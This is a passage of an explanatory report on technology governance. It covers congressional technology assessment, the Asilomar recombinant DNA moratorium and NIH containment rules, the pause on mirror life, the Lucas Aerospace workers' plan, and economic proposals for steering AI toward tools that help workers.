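Congress spent the quarter of a century after OTA's closure building a replacement, which suggests that other agencies had not been doing its work. In 2001 it let the GAO (now the Government Accountability Office) spend up to $500,000 on a trial assessment. The GAO chose to assess the use of fingerprints and other biometric technologies at the border, consulted 35 outside experts and reported in November 2002. In 2004 the House refused to give it $30 million for a permanent centre. From 2002 to 2019 the GAO published 16 technology assessments, slightly less than one a year. OTA's total of 750 includes many short documents, so the figures are not directly comparable, but the drop was large.

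In 2019 the GAO set up a Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics team. It began with 49 people and planned to grow to as many as 140, about OTA's size. That year the House also voted $6 million to reopen OTA, but the final law did not include the money. Congress never repealed the 1972 Act, so it could revive OTA by funding it and appointing a board.

The National Academy of Public Administration, which advises government on how to organise itself, reviewed whether to revive the OTA at Congress's request. It found that the number of committee staff fell by 38 per cent between 1981 and 2015, so Congress had fewer people who could use technical advice from any source. It recommended strengthening the Government Accountability Office and the Congressional Research Service and adding a small office under a science adviser. Michael McCord, a member of its panel, doubted that support for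 a revived OTA would last, since Congress had for 25 years chosen not to bring it back.

### Europe's parliamentary offices

European parliaments began setting up their own offices while OTA was still open. France did so in 1983, the Netherlands and Denmark in the mid-1980s, the European Parliament in 1987, Britain in 1989 and Germany in 1990. They adapted the American idea in different ways. In France, members of parliament investigate and write the reports themselves, so they already understand the findings when a debate begins. Britain's office is best known for briefings of about four pages, which are easier to finish before a vote than a long report.

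Denmark involved the public in technology assessment, whereas Congress had removed the public from OTA's board. For each consensus conference, the Danish Board of Technology chose about 15 volunteers with no special knowledge of the subject. They spent two weekends studying it and preparing questions for experts, questioned the experts in public over several days, and wrote a report they could all accept. After the first conference, on gene technology in 1987, the Danish parliament excluded work on animals from a national biotechnology research programme, as the panel had wanted. This is a clearer case of steering than most of OTA's, because the panel made a recommendation and parliament controlled the programme's funding.

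A panel of fifteen volunteers is too small to represent a country statistically, and a different panel might have reached a different answer. But the volunteers showed that ordinary people can question experts sensibly when they have time to prepare, which some witnesses in Washington had doubted. Denmark's government nonetheless ended public funding for the Danish Board of Technology after 2011, and the board continued as a private foundation.

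### Advice on AI

Congress now gets advice on AI from many places. The CRS answers members' questions, and the GAO published an assessment of generative AI's effects on people and the environment in April 2025. The GAO found that companies disclosed too little about their energy and water use for good estimates. A bipartisan House task force of 24 members finished a report with 89 recommendations in December 2024. Committees also hear from companies and campaigners, most of whom have a stake in the laws they discuss. The European Parliament's technology assessment panel has had its own centre for AI since 2019.

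OTA's usual pace would be a serious handicap in assessing AI. An 18-month study begun in mid-2025 would appear at the end of 2026 and describe models several generations old. Shorter studies and regularly updated assessments would help. But an office also needs access to the models it assesses, and the most informative evidence often comes from testing them before release, which companies and executive agencies do. Congress therefore depends again on the executive branch for facts it needs to judge the executive's policies, as it did in 1972, when members complained of being "outmanned and outgunned."

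The GAO's assessment team is also vulnerable to the kind of budget cuts that ended OTA. In 2025, House members proposed cutting the GAO's whole budget by about half, but the spending law passed that November kept it level.

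## Asilomar: how biologists paused and then resumed recombinant DNA research

The Office of Technology Assessment could advise Congress about research but could not stop it. In July 1974, while the office was working on its early studies, eleven American biologists persuaded colleagues around the world to put off certain genetics experiments. They also had no legal authority, so they relied on professional norms. The voluntary moratorium lasted seven months for most of the experiments.

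### Frog genes in bacteria

Recombinant DNA is DNA joined from different sources, often different species. Talbot's *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* describes the usual method. Besides their main chromosome, many bacteria carry small loops of DNA called plasmids. A biologist extracts a plasmid, cuts it open with an enzyme and mixes it with DNA cut in the same way from another creature, such as a frog. Some of the frog pieces join the loops. The biologist then puts the loops back into bacteria, which copy the frog gene along with their own each time they divide. The foreign DNA makes up less than a thousandth of the total, so the result is still a bacterium. But it can supply large amounts of a gene for study, or produce a human protein such as insulin.

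The usual host was *Escherichia coli*. Strains of it live in the human gut and exchange genes with other bacteria, some of which cause disease. A harmful gene that escaped from a laboratory inside *E. coli* might therefore spread.

Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, traces the alarm to the summer of 1971. Janet Mertz, a graduate student of the biochemist Paul Berg at Stanford, told a course that she planned to put genes from SV40 into *E. coli*. SV40 is a monkey virus that causes tumours in newborn laboratory animals. Robert Pollack, who taught the course, contacted Berg and urged him to stop. Berg saw no real danger at first, but he suspended the work that winter. In 1972 Mertz helped find a much easier way to join DNA and used it to combine SV40 with a plasmid. When someone at a meeting asked whether she had put the product into bacteria, she said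 she had destroyed it in a steam steriliser.

SV40 had contaminated early polio vaccines, and Singer (1977), in *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines*, noted that millions of people had received it without any sign of related illness. That was some reason to think the virus was harmless, but nobody knew what would happen if bacteria in the gut kept copying its genes.

Berg held a first meeting on the safety of such work in January 1973 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. Francis Black of Yale argued there that even five or ten deaths might be acceptable given the lives that cancer research could save. Berg thought that going ahead without trying to measure the hazards was playing Russian roulette, partly with the welfare of people who relied on scientists' judgment.

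Two other Californian scientists, Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, soon made the issue urgent. In March 1973 they joined plasmids that carried genes for antibiotic resistance and got *E. coli* to copy them. Boyer announced the result at a conference in June, where worried participants voted to write to the National Academy of Sciences. By October he and Cohen, working with John Morrow, another of Berg's students, had also got *E. coli* to copy frog DNA.

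### The letter and the conference

The Academy turned to Berg, who formed a committee. Its letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974), appeared in *Science* on 26 July. The committee asked scientists everywhere to defer two types of experiment. The first would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The second would join the DNA of animal viruses to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself. The committee asked them only to think carefully before using other animal DNA. It also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to study the hazards and write guidelines, and it called for an international meeting early in 1975.

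The signers admitted that their concern was based on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that the pause would delay or even end some worthwhile research. Cohen and Boyer both signed, so they were asking for limits on their own work.

About 150 people from 15 countries came to Asilomar in February 1975. Sixteen journalists also attended, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. After four days the participants agreed, though not unanimously, that most of the research should resume under safeguards. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) wrote in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* that containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. Protection would be strict at first, and scientists would adjust it as they learned more. They would still defer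 experiments with DNA from highly dangerous microbes, with toxin genes, or with more than ten litres of a culture that could make something harmful.

The meeting's most useful idea was biological containment, which means working with bacteria that can hardly survive outside a laboratory. Airlocks and gloves protect people only if everyone uses them properly, but the bacteria's weakness still offers protection if someone spills them.

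### Matching containment to risk

NIH issued its guidelines on 23 June 1976 and described them as stricter than the Asilomar recommendations (National Institutes of Health, 1976). The guidelines graded containment on two scales, one for the laboratory and one for the organism.

| Level | Requirement |
|---|---|
| P1 | Standard good practice, as in a hospital's microbiology laboratory |
| P2 | Added precautions, including safety cabinets for some operations |
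| P3 | Lower air pressure than in the rest of the building, so that air flows inward |
| P4 | An isolated facility with airtight cabinets that scientists reach into through glove ports |
| EK1 | K-12, a laboratory strain of *E. coli* that rarely settles in the human gut |
| EK2 | A weakened K-12, of which about one in 100 million at most should survive outside the laboratory |
| EK3 | An EK2 organism that has also passed tests in animals |

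In a "shotgun" experiment, a laboratory looked for a gene by cutting up all the DNA in an organism's cells and putting the pieces into bacteria. Shotgun experiments with DNA from primates, including people, fell into the strictest category because the DNA might carry hidden viruses or genes that would be active in a human body. Singer gives the requirement as either P3 with EK3 or P4 with EK2. NIH had not certified any EK3 organism by January 1977, so in practice the laboratory needed one of the few P4 facilities. It could move to cheaper and easier working conditions by learning more about the DNA it was handling. If it first purified the gene to 99 per cent and had evidence that no harmful genes were present, it could use P3 with EK2. Once it had isolated a single bacterial line and shown that this was safe, P2 with EK1 was enough.

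The EK2 figure also shows why volume mattered. If someone accidentally swallows 1,000 such bacteria, the expected number of survivors is 1,000 × 10⁻⁸, or one survivor per 100,000 such accidents. But ten litres of a dense culture can hold about 10¹³ bacteria. If all of it went down a drain, about 100,000 would survive.

The rules for recombinant DNA research depended on estimates of risk, which in 1976 were mostly guesses. Fredrickson, who was then the director of NIH, wrote in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that the agency's advisory committee ranked unproven hazards by parliamentary procedure. When the committee's chairman telephoned to say that the rules were finished, Fredrickson decided to hold a public hearing on them, and the chairman went back to his colleagues visibly disappointed.

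### Why the moratorium held

The National Library of Medicine reports that scientists universally observed the moratorium. One reason is that there were few scientists to persuade. If each laboratory has a 1 per cent chance of breaking a moratorium, ten laboratories will all comply about 90 per cent of the time, but a thousand will almost never all comply. The signers also controlled some of the main supplies. Boyer's laboratory was a major source of the cutting enzyme, and Cohen had the plasmid.

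Biologists who broke the moratorium risked losing their funding, because NIH paid for most of the research. They also had little to gain from breaking it secretly, since academic biologists make their names by publishing, and a paper has to describe its methods. Complying was fairly easy, too, because the moratorium covered only two types of experiment and a meeting was already planned. In the meantime, biologists could work on other material, such as frog DNA.

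Commercial pressure was low in July 1974 but grew quickly. According to Yi, Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique that November, while the moratorium was still in force. Boyer co-founded Genentech in 1976 to make drugs with it. Fredrickson wrote that by then the voluntary agreements made at Asilomar were losing their influence over scientists. In the race to clone the insulin gene, a team at the University of California, San Francisco, broke the new NIH rules. One known breach does not prove that cheating was common, but it happened when the potential profits were large and the rules were stricter than a request from colleagues.

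Caution also disadvantaged the scientists who showed it first. Mertz could have been the first person to clone a gene, but Cohen and Boyer did so with DNA that seemed safer, and they became the legal inventors of the technique. Scientists who hear about this may be slower to volunteer for the next pause.

### How NIH relaxed the rules

The guidelines needed revision within six months, but NIH had not included a procedure for changing them, and they stayed almost unchanged for two and a half years. Fredrickson also regretted that the molecular biologists who wrote them had not consulted more experts on infection. In June 1977 such experts met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, and agreed that K-12 was harmless and that inserting recombinant DNA could not make it cause disease.

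Two NIH virologists, Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin, tested the danger directly. They put the DNA of polyoma, a virus that infects mice very easily, into K-12 and gave the bacteria to mice by mouth and by injection. Bacteria carrying a single copy of the viral DNA did not infect the mice. Opponents of the research had sued to block the experiment, although it was designed to measure the hazard they feared, and lost in March 1978.

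Revised guidelines took effect on 2 January 1979. They exempted the least risky experiments, lowered the required containment for most others and set out a procedure for further changes, which NIH then used about every three months. In January 1980 NIH relaxed the rules for K-12, which about 80 per cent of studies used, according to the Congressional Research Service (1982). Congress considered at least a dozen bills but never passed a law on the subject.

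According to Talbot, thousands of laboratories had made millions of recombinant organisms by 1983 without any demonstrated harm. If a million independent trials produce no accident, statisticians can be 95 per cent confident that the chance of an accident is below about three in a million per trial. This record is good evidence about the experiments NIH allowed, but very weak evidence about those it prohibited. Some harms, such as a rare cancer, would also have been hard to detect.

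### Scientists as judges in their own case

The people who set the limits also wanted to do the experiments, and NIH's advisory committee originally consisted entirely of scientists. Most of their mistakes were rules stricter than later evidence justified, which the biologists who wrote them had to follow themselves. The group's narrow membership caused problems more through ignorance than self-interest. Specialists in infection could have told it much sooner that K-12 was an unlikely source of an epidemic. The same lack of expertise could lead a group to underestimate the next danger.

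The agenda was also narrow. It omitted biological weapons because people thought a treaty had largely settled the matter, according to Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines*. The treaty came into force on 26 March 1975, a month after the conference, and the Soviet Union went on to break it on a huge scale. In 1975 the molecular biologist Robert Sinsheimer, quoted by Inf'OGM (2025), complained that the participants had ignored the wider social and ethical implications, including the eventual engineering of human beings. They did not deal with commerce either, although Stanford had already applied for its patent and Berg knew about it.

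In the organisers' defence, a narrow agenda made agreement possible. People who will never agree about redesigning humans can still agree in four days on safety measures such as airlocks, and experiments can show whether those measures are necessary. This is a reasonable excuse for postponing the question of human engineering, which was decades away, but a poor one for leaving out patents, which would soon affect who did the research and how openly they shared it.

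Hardly anyone at Asilomar represented the public. Mertz thought society should decide whether a discovery benefited it, much as Feinberg had argued about freezing the dying. Cambridge, Massachusetts, the home of Harvard and MIT, gave its residents more of a say. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) describes how the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, called public hearings after reading in June 1976 that Harvard was planning a P3 laboratory. He asked why anyone would put such a laboratory in one of the most densely populated cities in the country. The city council appointed a review board of residents and halted the research that needed the most containment, for three months according to Scheffler and six according to Talbot.

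The board included a nurse, a social worker, an engineer and a former mayor who sold heating oil. They listened to more than 75 hours of testimony. In January 1977 they recommended allowing the research under the NIH guidelines, with a few extra restrictions. The council agreed but banned work at the P4 level. David Baltimore, an MIT biologist who had signed the 1974 letter, complained that the city prohibited research that NIH allowed. Still, residents with no background in the subject had reached roughly the same position as NIH's experts, and their neighbours had more reason to trust their judgment than the experts'.

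The local rules did not drive the industry away. When Biogen, an early biotechnology company, looked for an American site in 1980, its managers noted that Cambridge had already settled its dispute over recombinant DNA, while nearby towns were still unpredictable. In neighboring Somerville, residents' opposition made another company give up its plans for a laboratory. Biogen also wanted to be close to Harvard and MIT, so the regulations were probably not the main attraction. But they gave the company the confidence it needed that the city would not change its mind after it had spent millions of dollars on a building.

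### The 2025 anniversary and mirror life

Asilomar became the standard example of scientific restraint, and AI researchers borrowed its name for a set of principles in 2017. In February 2025, the fiftieth anniversary, more than 300 people met there to discuss the future of biotechnology, including weapons, which the 1975 meeting had left out. They also discussed Evo 2, an AI model trained on DNA sequences. Its developers had excluded viruses that infect people from the training data, but Rice University reports that within a month of publication a user had put the data back and posted the result online. A moratorium that relies on a few well-known laboratories can do little to stop users from making such changes.

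Participants spent the three months after the meeting drafting and endorsing 27 "entreaties" rather than a joint statement. Each entreaty needed support from only 10 per cent of the roughly 300 attendees. The campaign group GMWatch published a statement by critics who dismissed the summit as a closed event for people who stood to gain from the technology.

The entreaties covered mirror life, among other subjects. Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two forms that are mirror images, like a pair of hands. Life uses almost entirely left-handed amino acids and right-handed sugars, and a mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Immune systems and many of the natural enemies that keep bacteria in check recognise microbes largely by the shape of their molecules. They might fail to recognise a mirror bacterium, which could then cause severe infections and spread through the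 environment.

Nobody has made a mirror organism. In December 2024 a group of scientists warned in *Science* that nobody should make one without compelling evidence that it would be safe, and they published a 299-page technical report with the warning. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* notes that several of them had previously seen making mirror organisms as a long-term goal. They did not object to individual mirror molecules, which may make longer-lasting medicines. They thought a mirror organism was at least a decade away. Glickstein (2026) estimates ten to thirty years in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*.

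The scientists met again in Paris and Manchester, and in Singapore on 28 September 2026. By then they had something close to a professional norm. In *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026), the biologist John Glass said that "pretty much everyone" agreed with that description. But no government had made a binding commitment. *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, a Russian-language summary from kz24.news, reports that The Economist was still urging countries to agree not to fund the work. It also says British science advisers pointed out that reversed molecules might make it harder for a bacterium to infect ordinary cells. *Mirror life at the crossroads*, a report on two Japanese symposia, accepts the need for safety management but calls for an evidence-based framework and open discussion with the public.

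The Mint opinion column *AI has gotten away without the self-restraints that scientists employ* argues that the pause on mirror life has held because of five conditions. Scientists agreed that the harm would be uncontainable, no commercial money had gone into the work, the field was small, no state was racing to be first, and the pioneers were willing to give up their own projects. The column suggests that all five were necessary. The first was not necessary in 1974, when biologists paused even though they disagreed about the danger and most thought containment would work. The pause on mirror life has also been easy to keep so far because nobody yet knows how to make a mirror organism.

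Graded containment worked for recombinant DNA because biologists could start with harmless genes and weak bacteria, learn from them and then relax the rules. Mirror life offers fewer safe first steps. Researchers can study how immune cells respond to single mirror molecules, but the most direct test of whether a mirror bacterium is dangerous would require making one.

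## The Lucas Plan and economists' proposals for technology that helps workers

Biologists could pause recombinant DNA research because they controlled their own experiments, but engineering workers have much less say over what they make. In January 1976, shop stewards (workers elected to represent union members) at the British company Lucas Aerospace published a plan to use their skills for products such as heat pumps and kidney machines, so that their jobs would depend less on military aircraft. They could press for the plan only through bargaining, and the company refused to bargain over its products. Several economists now want governments to use taxes, research funding and law to push AI toward tools that make workers more valuable.

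### How the stewards drew up their plan

Lucas Aerospace made electrical, fuel and control systems for aircraft. About half of its output was for state-funded military contracts, according to *Lucas Plan*, an account of the dispute by the archive MayDay Rooms. *The Lucas Aerospace Plan* (Rai, 2016) counts 18,000 workers in 17 factories, divided among 13 unions. Job losses had reduced the workforce to about 13,000 by the time the plan appeared. The stewards had formed a Combine Committee of manual and office workers from all the sites, partly so that management could not deal with each factory separately.

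The company announced more cuts in 1974. That November the stewards discussed nationalising the company with the industry minister, Tony Benn, who had earlier defended the public's role in technology assessment. Lucas Aerospace was not on the government's nationalisation list, and Benn suggested that the stewards write their own plan.

The shop stewards began by asking about 180 outside experts and organisations what a workforce like theirs could make, but received only a handful of useful replies. They then sent their own members a questionnaire asking what machines each plant had, what skills its workers had, and what they could make that people needed. The stewards wanted members to answer as consumers as well as producers. The final document contained more than 150 product ideas, with market analysis and a survey of the firm's equipment and skills. It aimed to protect members' right to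 work by proposing other products, and to make sure that some of those products were useful to the community (Lucas Aerospace Combine Shop Steward Committee, 1976).

The questionnaire collected the kind of scattered knowledge that Polanyi thought no central planner could have. The market analysis mattered because workers know very well what their machines can do but are less reliable judges of what other people will buy.

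### What they wanted to make

Workers at the Wolverhampton plant had already designed the Hobcart, a small vehicle for children with spina bifida, a spinal condition that can make walking impossible. Mike Cooley, a design engineer and leading steward, later wrote that an Australian charity wanted 2,000 of them, but that Lucas would not make them because they did not fit its product range.

The hybrid power pack combined a small petrol engine with batteries and an electric motor. An ordinary car needs an engine big enough for hills and overtaking, which runs inefficiently the rest of the time. In the stewards' design, the engine ran at one steady, efficient speed to charge the batteries, and the batteries supplied the bursts of power.

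A third product was a bus that could run on both roads and railway lines. Its rubber tyres gripped the rails better than steel wheels do, so it could climb steeper slopes, and a new line would need fewer cuttings and tunnels.

The stewards also proposed a heat pump driven by a gas engine. If the engine turns 30 per cent of the gas's energy into motion, and the pump delivers three units of heat for each unit of motion, 100 units of gas yield 90 units of heat. Recovering half of the engine's 70 units of waste heat adds 35, for a total of 125. A gas boiler of the time would have delivered about 70 units from the same gas.

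The plan also covered how people would work. *The Lucas Plan*, an article in an online archive on workers' control, notes that the stewards looked for forms of organisation that would free the person at the machine instead of subordinating them. They were interested in "telechiric" devices, remote-controlled machines that copy the movements of a skilled worker's hands. A worker could operate one in a mine or under the sea from somewhere safe, and the job would still require their skill, which an automatic machine would make unnecessary.

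Several of these ideas reached the prototype stage outside the company. Researchers at Queen Mary College in London worked on the hybrid power pack, the Open University helped with a heat pump, and an engineer at North East London Polytechnic built a road-rail bus from an old coach. The plan's technical judgment was good. Hybrid cars and heat pumps became large industries, as did wind turbines, which the stewards also proposed. But Toyota did not start selling the Prius until 1997, too late to help workers whose jobs were at risk in 1976.

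### Why Lucas did not adopt the plan

Management rejected the plan within months and said it would keep to its existing aerospace business. It also declined to negotiate with the Combine Committee, which it did not recognise, and preferred to talk to each site through the usual channels. This soured relations more widely. In *Uneasy Peace at Lucas*, a management magazine article, Phillips (1976) warned that the company's handling of the plan could endanger the coming pay talks.

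The company had some commercial reasons for its refusal. A firm that builds a few hundred costly aircraft parts to exact standards is not set up to make cheap heaters by the thousand. The Lucas Aerospace Combine Shop Stewards Committee (1976) wrote in the plan's introduction that other parts of the Lucas group might be better placed to manufacture some of the products. But management was also defending its right to decide what the company made, and a proposal from the stewards threatened that right equally whether or not it was profitable.

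The unions' national officials gave little help. They negotiated with employers through an official confederation, and the stewards' committee, with members from 13 unions, looked like a rival. Ministers told the stewards to take the matter up with the company and the union officials. Benn might have done more, but the Prime Minister had moved him to the energy department in June 1975, seven months before the plan came out. The government paid for a large part of the company's work and could have attached conditions to its contracts, but chose not to.

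The stewards' economic argument deserved more attention from the Treasury. Suppose making heat pumps would lose Lucas £1,000 a year per worker, while each redundancy would cost the state £2,000 a year in benefits and lost taxes. Without a subsidy, Lucas would close the plant. If the state paid Lucas £1,500 a year per worker to keep it open, both would be £500 better off per worker than if it closed. This works only while the workers would otherwise be unemployed, because if most of them would soon find other jobs, the subsidy merely keeps them in less productive ones.

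Some critics doubted that the plan came from the whole workforce. *The Redirection of Production*, a hostile essay from the far left, calls it a project of draughtsmen, junior managers and an elite of shop stewards, and claims that manual workers were less interested and mostly feared unemployment. The essay gives little evidence, but the claim is plausible because designing new products is closer to a draughtsman's daily work than to a machine operator's. However, fear of unemployment was also a good reason to support the plan.

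The plan had some value as a bargaining tool. Science for the People's *The Lucas Plan* reports the surviving stewards' view that it raised morale and won public sympathy, which helped them defeat several attempts to cut jobs and close plants. The stewards are not neutral witnesses, and nobody can say how many jobs would have been lost without the plan. Lucas dismissed Cooley in 1981.

### Workshops in London

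Supporters of the plan then tried to pursue it without the company. Some stewards helped set up a research centre for alternative technology at North East London Polytechnic. After Labour won control of the Greater London Council in 1981, Cooley joined the council's enterprise board and set up Technology Networks, workshops where Londoners could use machine tools and get technical advice from polytechnic staff. People used them to develop products including electric bicycles and equipment for disabled people.

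This let people take part without an employer's permission. But a workshop can build one electric bicycle far more easily than it can finance a factory to make 10,000. *GLEB Technology Networks book advertisement* (2014), a short post about how the board promoted the workshops, mentions tensions over their social purpose, their politics and the kinds of knowledge they relied on. Smith's *Socially Useful Production* (2014) describes the wider movement as an "uneasy combination" of trade unionists and newer social movements. Margaret Thatcher's government abolished the council in 1986, and the workshops lost their main source of money.

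### Automation, augmentation and new work

The stewards' preference for machines that need a skilled operator is close to what economists now call augmentation, in which a machine helps a person do a task better or do something new. In automation, a machine takes over a task a person used to do. Stiglitz, in an interview with Fortune (2026), called augmenting tools "intelligence assisting" and compared them with the microscope and the telescope.

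The distinction is hard to apply because a tool that makes workers more productive does not always raise their pay. In *Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence*, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) attribute a worker's pay largely to how scarce their knowledge is. American school crossing guards and air traffic controllers both work to prevent collisions, but guards earn about $40,000 a year and controllers about $145,000. Almost anyone can learn the guard's job in a few days, while a controller needs years of training.

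They illustrate the point with three imaginary AI tools for aircraft mechanics, who earn a median of $79,000 in the United States. One tool watches through a camera on a hard hat and gives instructions so simple that untrained people can follow them. Airlines would no longer need to pay for a mechanic's training, so mechanics' pay would fall even if airlines hired more of them. Another tool suggests tests and repairs to a trained mechanic, who can then solve harder problems. This helps most mechanics, but it also lets beginners compete with veterans. The last tool trains aircraft mechanics to service spacecraft. Hardly anyone does that work yet, so the retrained mechanics wouldn't take anyone's job.

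Only technologies that create new expert tasks, like the last tool, count as unambiguously good for workers under this scheme. The history is encouraging, since more than six in ten Americans at work in 2018 had a job speciality that did not exist in 1940. But after 1980 much of the new work was in professional and managerial jobs, while automation mostly displaced people from factories and offices. The new jobs often required degrees that the displaced workers did not have.

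Korinek and Stiglitz reach a more surprising result about machines and pay. Let *σ* measure how easily firms can replace labour with capital. If machines become more productive relative to workers by some factor *m*, then the return on capital relative to wages changes by a factor of

*m*^((*σ* − 1)/*σ*).

Most economists think that *σ* is below 1. If it is 0.5, making machines 10 per cent more productive lowers capital's return relative to wages by about 9 per cent, because effective capital becomes more plentiful relative to workers. Making workers more productive has the opposite effect on relative incomes. Someone who wants to raise workers' share of income may therefore do better to improve machines than to make workers more productive. This applies when machines get better at tasks they already do, but labour's share falls when machines take over new tasks.

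### When is steering better than redistribution?

An economist would naturally object that governments should let firms use whatever technology produces most, then tax the winners and pay the losers. In a paper last revised in March 2026, Korinek and Stiglitz ask when that advice fails. They imagine a planner who chooses the economy's technology and cares about both total output and who receives it.

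Let *x* be the choice of technology and *F* total output. Person *i* has a market income of *y*ᵢ and pays a net tax of *T*ᵢ, which is negative for people who receive money. Moving money around has a cost, *φ*(*T*ᵢ), which can include the work and investment that taxes discourage. In the notation used here, the condition for the best technology in the 2025 text of Korinek and Stiglitz is

∂*F*/∂*x* = Σᵢ *φ*′(*T*ᵢ) · ∂*y*ᵢ/∂*x*.

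The left side is the extra output from a small change in technology. On the right, ∂*y*ᵢ/∂*x* is the change in one person's market income, and *φ*′ is the share that would be wasted if the government took an extra dollar from that person, so the sum is the cost of sharing out the new income. If transfers cost nothing, *φ*′ is zero and the planner maximises output. Otherwise, she stops short of maximum output if the remaining gains would go mostly to people the government already taxes heavily.

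A choice between two technologies makes this easier to see.

| | Workers | Owners | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology A | 50 | 60 | 110 |
| Technology B | 65 | 40 | 105 |

If transfers lose nothing, A is better. The government can move 15 from owners to workers, which gives workers the same 65 as under B and leaves owners with 45 instead of 40. If a fraction *s* of each transfer is lost, the government has to take 15/(1 − *s*) from owners to deliver 15 to workers. With a loss of 10 per cent, it takes about 16.7, and owners still keep more than 43. With a loss of 40 per cent, it takes 25 and owners keep only 35, so B would have been better for owners and no worse for workers. The two technologies are equally good at a loss of 25 per cent, where 15/(1 − *s*) = 20.

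The break-even loss is the output lost by choosing B divided by the income owners give up, or 5/20. The calculation assumes that society has already decided workers should get 65. Someone content with workers getting 50 has no reason to choose B.

Political limits matter as much as waste, since a transfer that Congress will not pass, such as Nixon's income floor, pays no one. Acemoglu (2025), in *Nobel Lecture*, combines technology and politics in one diagram. It draws a frontier showing how a society can divide income, either by redistributing under one technology or by switching to another. But a legislature that will not tax owners to pay workers may also refuse to give up output to help workers, since owners lose either way.

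*The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) favours redistribution. In its model, taxes on labour income do not distort the economy, unlike taxes on production or products, so a government can compensate the losers from AI without reducing growth. This is consistent with Korinek and Stiglitz's condition when *φ*′ is zero. The disagreement is about how wasteful taxes are in practice, where taxes on labour do discourage some work.

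A small amount of steering can raise workers' income considerably while reducing output only slightly. In an example from Korinek and Stiglitz, machines do some of the tasks and people do the rest. With equal amounts of capital and labour, output is highest when machines do half the tasks, and workers then get half the income. If machines do only 40 per cent, output is 2 per cent lower than at half, but workers' income is almost 18 per cent higher. If they do 22 per cent, output is 15 per cent lower than at half and workers' income is 32 per cent higher. Reducing automation below 22 per cent lowers workers' income as well as output.

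Steering can even increase output when firms choose technology to weaken their workers' bargaining position. Suppose one method produces 110, of which workers can bargain for 60 because nobody else knows how to do the job. A simpler method produces 105, but anybody can do it, so workers get only 45. The owners prefer the simpler method because it leaves them 60 instead of 50. Acemoglu and his co-authors cite evidence that firms aim automation at tasks where workers earn more than they could elsewhere.

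### Taxes, public money and workers' rights

Acemoglu and colleagues list nine kinds of policy, of which tax reform is the most general. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo estimated in 2020 that American firms faced an effective tax of more than 25 per cent on labour, but only about 5 per cent on equipment and software. If a person can do a job for $36 an hour before tax and a machine can do it for $38, taxes of 25 and 5 per cent raise the firm's cost to $45 for the person and $39.90 for the machine. The firm saves $5.10 an hour by automating, although the machine uses $2 more in resources. Equal tax rates would end this waste, and no official would have to decide which machines are good for workers. But in July 2025 Congress permanently restored a rule that lets firms deduct the full cost of new equipment immediately, which favours machines even more.

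Public purchasing could work faster in health care and education. Government insurance pays for 43 per cent of American health spending, and public money covers 92 per cent of spending on schools. A 2009 law used payments and penalties to get hospitals to adopt electronic records, and the share that had them rose from about 10 per cent to nearly 100 per cent in less than a decade. Government could pay more readily for care by nurses who use AI to do work once reserved for doctors. Many states would first have to relax their licensing rules, which doctors' associations have long defended.

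The federal government spent nearly $3 billion a year on AI research between 2022 and 2024. Acemoglu and his co-authors would direct some of this to tools that work well alongside people, and would use competitions so that officials don't have to pick the winner in advance. They also recommend stronger antitrust enforcement, AI experts inside government, and legal rights for workers over their expertise when companies use it to train AI. Employees whose recorded work is used to train an AI system may be helping to replace themselves without being paid for it.

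In *The Turing Trap* (2022), Erik Brynjolfsson puts more weight on researchers' goals. He argues that AI's long-standing goal of matching human abilities leads to machines that replace people, who then lose bargaining power. A different goal, he argues, would produce machines that do what people cannot. He also wants tax rules to stop favouring capital over labour.

Bargaining has worked better for Hollywood screenwriters than it did for workers at Lucas. The writers went on strike in 2023, and their new contract prevents studios from requiring them to use AI. The studios already recognised their union, and the writers could stop most scripted production. Limits on how studios used AI were also a much smaller demand than choosing the company's products.

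### Can anyone tell which tools will help?

Governments have a poor record of picking successful technologies, and tools that help workers may be even harder to pick. Acemoglu and his co-authors give a good example against their own case. Empowerment Companion is an AI assistant that guides cleaners, many of them disabled, through their tasks and checks the results. Amazon uses its Amazon Flex app to hire, monitor and dismiss delivery drivers. They think that the two probably use similar technology and that the difference lies in what the designers intended. They cannot predict which design will succeed, or whether employers will start using the cleaners' assistant for surveillance.

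It can be hard to tell whether a technology helps workers, even with years of data. Korinek and Stiglitz cite Google Maps as an example of one that does, because it has enabled millions of people to earn money as drivers, and contrast it with Waymo's driverless cars. But navigation software also made ride-hailing possible. According to Acemoglu and his co-authors, the number of American taxi drivers and chauffeurs rose from about 289,000 in 2000 to 780,000 in 2018, while their average earnings fell from 67 to 55 per cent of the national average. A planner in 2000 would have needed to foresee that new drivers would gain and existing ones would lose, and to decide whose interests mattered more.

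Acemoglu's *Distorted Innovation* (2023) takes a middle position between leaving innovation to the market and directing it closely. Governments can do this by favouring a broad class of technology and letting companies compete within it. For example, they can support tools that assist nurses without knowing which company makes the best one. Klinova and Korinek's *AI and Shared Prosperity* (2021) proposes that developers estimate how much demand for labour a system will create and displace, including the jobs created when a richer society spends more. Such estimates will often be wrong, but few companies currently make any.

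Evidence from tools already in use is better. In 2024, a Chinese delivery platform added a feature that turned deaf couriers' text into speech and customers' speech into text. Couriers with hearing impairments had been completing fewer orders and getting worse reviews than others with similar experience. The feature closed the gap in reviews, and their overall performance then rose above that of hearing couriers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, whose payroll study found falling employment among young Americans in occupations exposed to AI, also separated jobs where people mostly used AI to automate work from jobs where they mostly used it for help. The decline was concentrated in the jobs where AI was mostly used to automate. This supports the distinction between automation and augmentation, though the jobs may differ in other ways.

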